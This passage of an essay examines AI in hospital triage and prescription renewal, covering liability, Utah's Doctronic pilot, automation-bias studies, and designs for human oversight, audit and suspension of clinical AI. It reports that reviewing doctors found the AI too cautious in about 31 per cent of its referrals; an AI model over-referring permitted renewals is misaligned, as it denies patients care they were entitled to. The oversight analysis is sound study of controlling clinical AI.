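Reading the wrong scan looks like a defect under almost any test. The family would have much more trouble if the program had read everything correctly and ranked Suarez second because the hospital had set it to count chances of survival and not years of life. A program that did what the hospital asked is hard to call defective, since every ranking puts someone last. The family's complaint would then be about the hospital's rule. Courts are often reluctant to decide how a hospital should divide its beds, so the family might be unable to win a claim against anyone.

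### Blame and the nearest human

Dr Goodwill is the easiest of the three defendants to find, because her name is in the notes and the family has met her. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warned in 2019 that people in her position can become a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

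One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Much of the public discussion focused on the serious mistakes they then made. But years of reliable automation had given them little practice in handling the plane at that altitude, and the airline and the manufacturer had more influence over that than the pilots did.

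Dr Goodwill could be in a similar position. A lawyer can ask why she didn't check the program's work if she follows it and Suarez dies, or why she ignored a tested tool if she overrules it and Webster dies. She is formally free to decide, so the company can truthfully say that a doctor made the final decision, but she may have only two minutes and no way to see how the program ranked the patients.

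A doctor who ignores a scan on her own screen is still at fault, but Elish argues that a doctor's share of the blame should depend on how much she could control. The hospital has much more say over that than the doctor does, because it decides how much time she has, what the screen shows and whether she can overrule the program without a reprimand. It could also promise in writing to defend any clinician who follows its approved procedure and to cover the costs.

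### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah tried to settle some of these questions before anyone was hurt. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Renewing a prescription isn't triage and is rarely a tragic choice, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to leave a responsibility gap here. The pilot is an example of what happens to liability when a doctor is less involved.

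The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks her latest prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

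The original list had 192 drugs. Many are mild, but the list also included apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, so a wrong renewal could do serious harm. Utah later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay.

#### How much review, and for how long

Under the agreement, doctors must check the prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them. They check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy has received it, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. Only approval in advance ends after the first 250 patients, although some accounts say that oversight of individual renewals ends there. Once sampling begins, at least nine out of ten renewals may never reach a doctor unless the software refers the case or the patient or a pharmacist asks for a doctor.

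Those later phases had not begun when officials and reporters last described the pilot. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody assessed them. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician still approved every renewal. It added that the company could not move on just by reaching 250 patients, and would have to show consistent safety first. Doctors were still approving every renewal in October.

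Origo gives the first results from this supervised phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in about 31 per cent of them.

Some of the 65 may only have needed more information. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements up to that point as a minor-to-moderate risk at most and recorded no serious safety incidents. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement with reviewers doesn't by itself show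 that the tool is safe to use alone.

Utah has since set a more specific standard. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The company behind the newer acne pilot must reach at least 95 per cent, and never miss a patient who should not take the drug, before doctors can reduce their checks (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short of that, although the two companies' figures may not measure the same thing.

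#### Who would pay

Suppose the AI renews a patient's apixaban even though she reported unusual bruising, and she then has a serious bleed. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring its system, and it leaves the patient free to sue the company. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the two state regulatory offices that signed the agreement. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but specifies no amount or insurance policy, so a patient with a large claim would depend on what the company could pay.

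Utah has promised not to take licensing action against a doctor whose name appears on the AI's prescription renewals but who does nothing else and has no direct contact with the patient. That promise doesn't stop the patient from suing the doctor for malpractice, and a court would then have to decide what a doctor owes to someone she has never met or assessed. The newer acne prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Holland & Knight explain that in the agreements covering those prescriptions, too, the state has given up only its own enforcement. The companies and clinicians are not protected from lawsuits, and the professional standard of care is unchanged.

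As written, these terms leave a smaller responsibility gap than Matthias feared. A patient knows which company to sue, and the company must log every decision the AI makes. The claim may still be difficult to prove, because the patient would have to show that a competent prescriber would have stopped the drug and that stopping it would have prevented the bleed.

#### The objection from federal law

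Utah can waive its own rules for its pilot of autonomous AI prescription renewals, but not federal law. Gerke, Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh questioned in the New England Journal of Medicine whether the pilot is lawful. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* describes their two main legal points. If the software is a medical device, it would typically need FDA authorisation before use, even in a pilot, and it does not appear to have had that review. Federal law also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, and Gerke interprets that phrase to mean a licensed human.

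The first point applies already, since patients deal with the software directly. The second matters less while a physician approves every renewal, but it would matter more as soon as the AI began sending prescriptions to pharmacies on its own. Utah could reply that states decide whom to license, and that it has chosen to let this system act. But the state has waived penalties for the company and its doctors, which is not the same as licensing the software. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests its sponsors thought the law needed changing, or at least clarifying.

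Gerke and her co-authors also doubt that automatic renewal will do much for patients who don't take their medicine, because many are put off by side effects, cost or a complicated routine. They accept it may help in narrowly defined situations. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, an article in JAMA Health Forum, is more favourable and credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards.

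The FDA could settle much of the legal dispute, but it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA's inaction doesn't make the pilot lawful, but private citizens, including injured patients, can't sue to enforce the federal drug law. In many states a patient can cite a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence, but only after she has been injured, and she would have to persuade a judge that the rule meant what Gerke says it means.

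## What can human oversight catch, and where should it sit?

Utah's main safeguard against bad AI prescriptions has been a doctor who approves each renewal, and a hospital that bought triage software would probably promise its patients something similar. Clinician approval is easy to explain and links every decision to a named person, but it protects patients only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have often tested whether clinicians can do this in diagnosis, but much less often in triage. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that the studies concentrated on diagnostic interpretation. Many discussed accountability and patient safety, but few tested either.

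### What a reviewer adds

A recent meta-analysis pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, according to Rajiva Gupta's summary in the Hindustan Times, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. AI therefore usually helps clinicians, but adding a clinician to an AI, as oversight does, often doesn't improve the result.

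*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which discusses the same meta-analysis, reports that teams of clinicians and AI did better when the clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. Having a doctor approve a finished recommendation is closer to handing the case over.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most not about medicine. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse.

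A 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, shows how this can happen with doctors. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with a language model and half without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, so the physicians who did have it must often have had access to a better answer and not used it. The medical reference service epocrates cites research that found reluctance to follow algorithms in 75 per cent of studies on the subject, most strongly among experts. The model in the trial was GPT-4, now several generations old, and written cases suit a model better than a patient who has to be examined.

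A reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a program makes 1,000 triage decisions and gets 100 wrong. A doctor reviews them all, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 3 per cent of the right ones. She removes 40 errors and adds 27, which leaves 87. A better program gets only 30 wrong. The same doctor now removes 12 errors and adds 29, which leaves 47, so patients would have had fewer errors if she had gone home. Review reduces the number of errors only when

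(1 − a) × c > a × w,

where a is the program's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. With this doctor, the two sides are equal when the program is right about 93 per cent of the time.

The hospital might still want her there, because some errors are much worse than others. If one of the 12 errors she corrects involves a patient who is bleeding, and the 29 she adds are short delays for people with sprained wrists, her patients are better off.

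### When the advice is wrong

People tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors trained in AI would still do this. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got suggestions without errors, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

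Physicians who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed suggestions in half their cases scored 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the sound suggestions helped both groups equally, each flawed one lowered the score for that case by about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation that suggests it is. Wrong recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below where it started. The same article reports that an explanation can sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, so they may defer more to a ranking of 30 patients, which is very hard to check.

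Experience helps radiologists catch an AI's errors, but not enough. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a real product that was wrong that often. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but a radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row may be even less ready for the next wrong one.

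Not every study agrees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, though medical students deferred to it more. The physicians in Pakistan may have had less experience, or their cases may have been harder to judge without help. A hospital can't assume its own doctors will be as resistant to bad advice.

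Warnings can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians suggestions from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

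A traffic light of this kind works because a diagnosis is right or wrong, and three other models are unlikely to all make the same mistake. It would be much less useful to Dr Goodwill. If her program recommends Webster and the other models recommend Suarez, a red light might mean that the program has misread a scan, or only that the models give age different weight. A green light might mean only that all four share a priority that nobody at the hospital has approved.

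### Do doctors keep the skill to disagree?

People who review AI advice every day but seldom make the decisions themselves may gradually get worse at making them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the tool arrived (795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent in the three months after (648 examinations).

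Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why this may not be a loss of skill. The patients in the two periods differed, for example in the proportions who were women or had sedation, and adjustment may not have removed all the effects. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. If the tool made the clinics busier, doctors might have hurried without becoming less skilled.

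A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the tool and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 7 per cent lower afterwards (confidence interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher), so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but after they stopped using it they neither kept the improvement nor did worse than before.

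The two studies measured different things and used different tools. The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without AI, which might encourage them to relax on the days without it, whereas the Norwegians stopped using AI altogether. AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned with AI did better on quality measures when they later worked without it, although the study covered only six doctors.

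Triage could be more vulnerable than colonoscopy, though none of these studies tested that. A nurse in an emergency department rarely finds out what happened to the patients she told to wait, so she would have little chance to notice her judgement slipping.

### Twenty doctors and one pattern

All these experiments tested whether a reviewer can spot a wrong answer. In choices between patients, the results can be unfair even if every answer is defensible.

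Suppose a group of hospitals uses one program to allocate intensive care beds. In 400 decisions a year, it has to choose between two patients with almost equal prospects, one who speaks fluent English and one who needs an interpreter. It gives the bed to the patient who needs an interpreter only 160 times, when a fair program would do so about 200 times. This may be because notes taken through an interpreter are shorter and the program counts missing details against the patient.

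Twenty doctors each approve 20 of these decisions. On average, each sees the patient with the interpreter get the bed 8 times instead of 10. A fair program would produce 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time, so a doctor who kept count would have no reason to complain. Across all 400 decisions, a fair program would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 10,000 times. About 40 people a year lose a bed that a fair program would have given them, even though a doctor approved every decision and none of the approvals was unreasonable.

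A reviewer may not see both patients. Doctors at British transplant centres review each liver offer, but they judge whether the organ suits their own patient. They do not see the younger patients who scored lower. Attia and colleagues found the gap between age groups by analysing many patients together, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap in extra care the same way.

Doctors' loyalty to their own patients is also a problem. A treating doctor who is allowed to override the ranking has a strong reason to do so when her own patient loses out, and little reason when her patient is favored over someone else. Each override moves another patient down, and that patient's doctor may be less assertive or off duty. The hospital's reviewers would then be reordering patients by a different rule from the one the program uses to rank them.

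### From advice to action

Hospitals have many options for human involvement between an AI that only gives advice and one that is fully automated. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* argues that existing rules are unclear about how oversight should change as a system gains autonomy. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale. The table applies it to an imagined program in Dr Goodwill's unit.

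| Level | Name | What the program might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows which beds are free and each patient's latest results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends Suarez for the last bed and gives reasons |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the bed booking and the notice that postpones Webster's surgery, then sends both if Dr Goodwill approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Books beds itself within set limits, for example only while three or more are free |
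| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the unit's beds and surgery list for days, changing its plans as patients get better or worse |

One of the two most important boundaries is between A1 and A2, where the program starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. Liu and Liu would require a person who knows the facts of the case to authorise each one explicitly. Preparing actions changes what is easiest for a tired doctor to do. At A2 she only has to click to authorise the order for Suarez, while at A1 she has to write it herself and might notice a problem as she does.

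Decision support becomes autonomous clinical AI between A2 and A3, where the program starts to act without anyone authorising the particular case. UpDoc, a tool that the FDA cleared in 2025, seems to work at about this level. Gupta explains that it gives insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes, within targets and limits that their clinicians set, and can withhold its advice or tell a patient to get help.

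Each level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, not to a whole product, so Dr Goodwill's program could be at A3 for moving routine patients to an ordinary ward and at A1 for the last bed. The levels also describe who has authority to act, not who has influence. If doctors follow an A1 program's ranking 99 times out of 100, the program in effect decides who gets the beds. Liu and Liu therefore record influence separately.

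The British liver scheme is hard to place on the scale. A doctor approves each transplant, so the operation is far from autonomous, but no doctor approves the comparison that determines which patient is offered the liver. The scheme looks much more like A3 than A1 in how it weighs one patient against another.

Liu and Liu don't claim that hospitals should move up the scale, and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. They also want independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which sorts tasks into four tiers, gives a stricter answer for the last bed. Its Tier 0 is for work that hospitals should not delegate, such as high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify, urgent or potentially irreversible, and the choice between Webster and Suarez meets all of these criteria. Sorting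 a day's routine referrals by urgency would probably suit a less restrictive tier, because staff have time to check and change the order.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although knowing about it did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from it.

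Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not require a clinician to approve every triage decision. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the interpreter example, six months of logs would cover about 200 close decisions, enough to make the pattern hard to dismiss as chance. But somebody would have to look for the pattern, and the logs would have to record who needed an interpreter.

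The rules for emergency triage were due to apply from August 2026, but that July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices that need certification by an outside body apply from 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates. A triage program may fall into both categories, so a hospital would need advice on which date applies to each duty. It's also unclear whether Dr Goodwill's case counts as emergency triage, since both of her patients are waiting for planned operations.

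American rules rely more on the individual reviewer. The FDA's January 2026 exemption depends on whether a doctor can check the basis for a program's recommendation. Zikry's example in the Los Angeles Times is a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction before she signs the prescription. She can look up both drugs in a minute and decide for herself.

The exemption makes sense for that kind of tool but fits a ranking badly, because the basis for Suarez's position includes every other patient's record and the weights that produced the order. A doctor could read his whole chart and still not know why he came second. Much triage software would probably be too time-critical to qualify anyway. For tools that do qualify, the FDA relies on doctors to catch mistakes, but the trials of wrong advice suggest they will miss many.

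### Four ways to oversee a ranking

A hospital can have a clinician approve each case or review only the exceptions, have an auditor examine the overall results, or give someone the power to suspend the program.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | Wrong or outdated facts about the patient on the screen | Plausible mistakes, and patterns across patients |
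| Review of exceptions | Close or unusual cases that the program flags | Mistakes the program makes with confidence |
| Audit of the pattern | Groups that lose too often, and scores that measure the wrong thing | One-off disasters, and groups too small to measure |
| Power to suspend | Further harm once somebody has noticed a problem | Harm already done, and problems nobody has noticed |

Having a doctor approve each case is the best of the four forms of oversight at catching an old scan or a patient who has got worse since the morning, provided the doctor has time to look. If a hospital makes 1,000 ranking decisions a month and can spare 40 hours of senior doctors' time to review them, the doctors have 2.4 minutes for each decision. If they reviewed only the 100 closest decisions, they would have 24 minutes for each.

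*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that the AI act alone on cases that meet agreed criteria and support clinicians with the rest. This should use clinicians' time better than having them check every case. The weakness is that the AI's output determines which cases a human sees. The model that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk would not have flagged them, because its output showed no uncertainty about them.

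It would help if the doctors also reviewed 50 of the other 900 decisions at random. If 18 of the 900 are wrong, they have nearly a two in three chance of picking at least one, though they would still have to recognise it as wrong. Staff also need to know what the program does without them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats a clinician's surprise at an action she didn't direct as a safety event, even if the action was correct, because someone who doesn't know what a system may do can't oversee it.

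An audit is the only one of the four designs likely to find the bias against patients with interpreters, and it takes time. After three months, the program would have made about 100 close decisions and given the bed to the patient with the interpreter about 40 times. A fair program would choose that patient 40 times or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time, so the auditor would have good reason to investigate. By then about ten patients would have lost a bed because of the bias. If only 12 patients a year needed an interpreter, the auditor might never be sure. The auditor would also have to rule out other explanations, since patients with interpreters might have slightly worse prospects for reasons the hospital thinks should count.

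For rare groups, the hospital could instead test the program before it ranks any real patients, using invented pairs of patients who differ only in whether they need an interpreter. This test would find a direct effect of needing an interpreter, but could miss the effect of shorter notes unless the testers also shortened the notes.

Whoever has the power to suspend the system relies on the other designs, or on patients' complaints and appeals, to learn that something is wrong. Suspension can also be automatic. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, a November 2026 paper, proposes that a system should lose some or all of its permission to act when conditions change too much or mistakes become harder to correct, and regain it only after a person has reconsidered. An alert wouldn't be enough, because the system could carry on while nobody read it.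 The restriction has to come early enough for staff to understand the situation and still change the outcome.

In Dr Goodwill's unit, the hospital could withdraw the program's permission to book beds when only one is left. She would then decide before either operation began, since she can't take the bed back once Webster is in surgery. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly argues that human oversight is most meaningful before serious or irreversible actions, not as a nominal last check. Withdrawing permission would slow the hospital when it is busiest, and leave Dr Goodwill with the decision she might have wanted the program to make. It also wouldn't free the beds the program booked earlier in the week, which may be why only one is left.

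Suspending a ranking program works only if staff can take over. A department that has used one for five years may have nurses who have never ordered a full waiting room without it. Staff could triage without the program on one randomly chosen day each fortnight, with its ranking recorded but hidden from them. The nurses would keep up their triage skills, and the auditor could compare the program's rankings with theirs. Patients who came on those days might get worse care if the program is better than the nurses, so the hospital would have to decide how many such days it could justify.

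## Who should set the trade-off, and how can a patient contest it?

An auditor can check whether a program follows the hospital's rule, but Suarez may think the rule itself is wrong, and reasonable people might agree with him. He can fairly ask who chose the rule, why he should accept it, and how he can contest it before the hospital gives the bed to someone else.

In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) argued that people who disagree about principles, such as how much priority to give the worst off, may still agree on a fair way to decide. National commissions in several countries had written principles for rationing, but these were too general to settle real disputes.

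### Four conditions for a fair process

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed "accountability for reasonableness" after studying how American health plans and public insurers set limits on care. Sabin lists its four conditions in *Accountability for Reasonableness in Tanzania* (2007). He and Daniels designed the conditions for organisations, but each can be applied to a program that ranks patients.

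The first is publicity. People must be able to see a decision and the reasons for it, and Sabin wants organisations to publicise both without being asked. A hospital would have to publish what its program predicts, how it weighs patients against each other, and why. If the hospital announced only that the program counts survival over five years, Suarez would know the rule but not why the sixth year doesn't count. Hospitals may find this harder than it sounds. Fifteen of the 21 pandemic guidelines that Aquino and colleagues reviewed named transparency as a value, yet many of the 21 didn't explain their own conclusions.

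The second condition, relevance, requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs fairly. Ranking Suarez lower because he had no insurance would fail this condition. But fair-minded people can accept both saving more lives and saving more years of life as relevant, so the condition doesn't settle which should take priority. Critics have also objected that the condition lets a health service sacrifice individuals for a group, as long as the service cites cost-effectiveness.

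Patients must also be able to challenge decisions and get them revised. A patient may want the hospital to correct a mistake in her own case or to change the rule for everyone, and these requests need different procedures. The last condition, enforcement, requires someone to make sure the hospital meets the other three. Sabin gives this job to local systems and their leaders, but if the hospital buys its software, its leaders may not have the power to do it. If the supplier treats the weights as a trade secret, the hospital can't publish them, so it has to reach an agreement on publication before it signs the contract.

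A fair process doesn't make every result acceptable. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness: an update*, add that decisions must also satisfy more general requirements of justice, such as not discriminating.

### Must the program be explainable?

It is difficult to make the reasons for a decision public if nobody knows why a program gave a patient a particular score. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that fair procedure requires explainability when AI allocates scarce treatment. Without an explanation, staff can't check whether the program relied on something irrelevant, and responsibility is harder to trace if a patient who was refused treatment dies.

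Their example is liver transplantation. MELD, the usual score for urgency, originally combined three blood tests in a way that anyone could follow. Neural networks may predict more accurately how long a particular liver will last in a particular patient, but they don't show how much each input counted. Even if designers leave out a patient's address or ethnicity, the network may infer it from a combination of clinical details.

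London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, took the opposite view. As Rueda and colleagues summarise the argument, doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without fully understanding how they work, because there was good evidence that the drugs were effective. London thinks that carefully testing a program's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works, and that demanding explanations may make some programs less accurate.

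Giving up accuracy for explainability can lead to more deaths. Suppose a group of hospitals allocates 1,000 beds a year, and 620 of the patients who get them survive when an opaque program chooses, compared with 612 when a simpler, readable program does. Eight more deaths a year is a lot to accept in exchange for explanations, and the families of those eight would also have grounds for complaint. The public may agree. Rueda and colleagues cite research in which people preferred accuracy when the two conflicted over scarce treatments. In another study, most members of two citizens' juries chose accuracy for kidney transplants but explainability for criminal justice. The choice is sometimes unnecessary, since some medical programs have achieved both.

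The comparison with lithium supports only part of what a triage program does. A trial of lithium measures something the patient wants, and her taking it doesn't deprive anyone else. A test of a triage program can show how well it predicts survival, but not whether survival should decide who gets the bed. London's argument is therefore a good defence of using predictions nobody can explain, but it doesn't justify the rule for allocating beds. Rueda and colleagues accept something close to this. They say a hospital that can't explain a prediction still owes patients an account of why it adopted the program and which ethical criteria guide the allocation.

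Some value judgements can still be hidden in the prediction. If patients from a poor district survive less often, an accurate program may rank them lower, and it would score better on accuracy tests for doing so. An audit could find the pattern, but the hospital would then have to decide whether to give up some accuracy to change it.

Rueda and colleagues are less worried about opaque programs that only set the order in which everyone gets treated. That is reasonable for a hip operation, but a patient with cancer may die because of the wait.

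*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* points out that doctors also rely on intuition when they admit patients to intensive care, and that nobody holds them to the same standard as AI. This is a fair objection to demanding a perfect explanation from software. A doctor can at least answer questions about her decision, although she may have thought of her reasons afterwards.

Explanations of software can have the same fault. One common method fits a simple model to the outputs of an opaque program and uses that model to explain them. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues object that the opaque program still makes the decision. Suarez might hear that his weak heart had counted against him when the program had mostly relied on something else. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even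 approximations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. An approximation may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to take advice, but it is an unreliable basis for an appeal.

A model simple enough to read avoids this problem. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends such models partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate opaque ones. But in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads heart traces, most clinicians said they didn't need to know how the software reached its answer if it was highly accurate. That software doesn't put one patient ahead of another, however. When patients compete, a better reason to use a readable model is that the patient who loses can check the calculation.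 *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all opaque medical AI.

### What a refused patient needs to know

Suarez can't appeal unless he knows what kind of decision he is appealing. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that disputes over ending treatment often arise because doctors haven't made clear whether they want to stop because they think the treatment would fail or because someone else needs the resource. If the hospital thinks surgery wouldn't help Suarez, he needs a second medical opinion. If the hospital is rationing surgery, his doctors may agree that it would help him, and he needs to know how the hospital compared him with other patients.

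He also needs the facts the program used about him, with their dates, so that he or his surgeon can spot an old scan. And he needs to know how close he came to getting the bed. Suppose he scored 71 and Webster, who got the bed, scored 74. Staff could enter the new scan and run the program again. If his score rose to 77, he missed out because of the old scan, but if it rose only to 72, he would have missed out anyway. This check works even if nobody can explain the program, as long as the hospital has kept the version and inputs it used. The hospital can't show him Webster's records, so an independent reviewer would have to check her score for him.

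The EU's AI Act requires less detail. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suarez might learn from it that a program had ranked him on his chance of survival, but not necessarily that the program had used the wrong scan.

None of this helps him if it arrives after Webster's operation. The University of Pittsburgh's model triage policy, written for the COVID-19 pandemic, limited appeals because time was short. A patient who was refused a ventilator could claim only that the triage team had miscalculated his priority score, and the team would recalculate it. He could not object to the scoring system itself. That limit is sensible when a decision is urgent, but the hospital also needs another place to hear objections to the rule, preferably before a shortage.

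Very ill people rarely appeal, and Suarez would have to appeal in a second language. A hospital that waits for complaints will mostly correct mistakes for patients with a determined relative, such as Webster's son. The hospital could instead recheck the facts for everyone who misses a bed by fewer than, say, five points, and give each of them someone to argue their case.

### Letting experts choose the weights

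An expert body usually sets the weights, as in Britain's liver scheme. Experts know the evidence and can apply one rule to everybody. NICE also works this way, and Daniels and Sabin report that their framework helped shape NICE's approach to social value judgements.

But expert panels don't always give their reasons. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined panels working to reduce waiting times in Ontario. Most used similar reasons, but they never set these out explicitly or applied them consistently. The public took no part in the decisions, so nobody could tell whether they would have considered the same reasons relevant. Adding one member of the public may not be enough. Daniels describes a study of two committees on new technologies, in which the heart committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

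Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, think experts should advise but not decide. Experts can estimate how long patients are likely to live, and ethicists can judge which arguments are coherent, but neither has special authority to choose between saving more lives and saving more years of life. Battisti and Mannelli would leave the final decision on triage criteria to one or more political representatives, perhaps three from the governing majority and two from the opposition. Doctors would still apply the criteria to their patients. Battisti and Mannelli see no reason to treat triage differently from other public spending, since governments already make value judgments when they divide money between hospitals and schools.

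But governments often delegate decisions about values to bodies such as NICE, and can still overrule or replace them. Such a body may be accountable enough if it publishes its reasons. Politicians also answer mainly to majorities, and patients with rare conditions will always be a minority. Battisti and Mannelli rely on existing law and expert advice to prevent discrimination. In Germany, parliament acted only after disabled people went to the constitutional court.

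### Learning the weights from the public

A hospital could infer the weights from the public's choices instead of electing someone to choose them. Rachel Freedman and colleagues tried this for kidney exchange in 2020. Some patients have a relative who wants to donate a kidney but doesn't match, and an exchange swaps donors between these patients. A program searches for the set of swaps that provides the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

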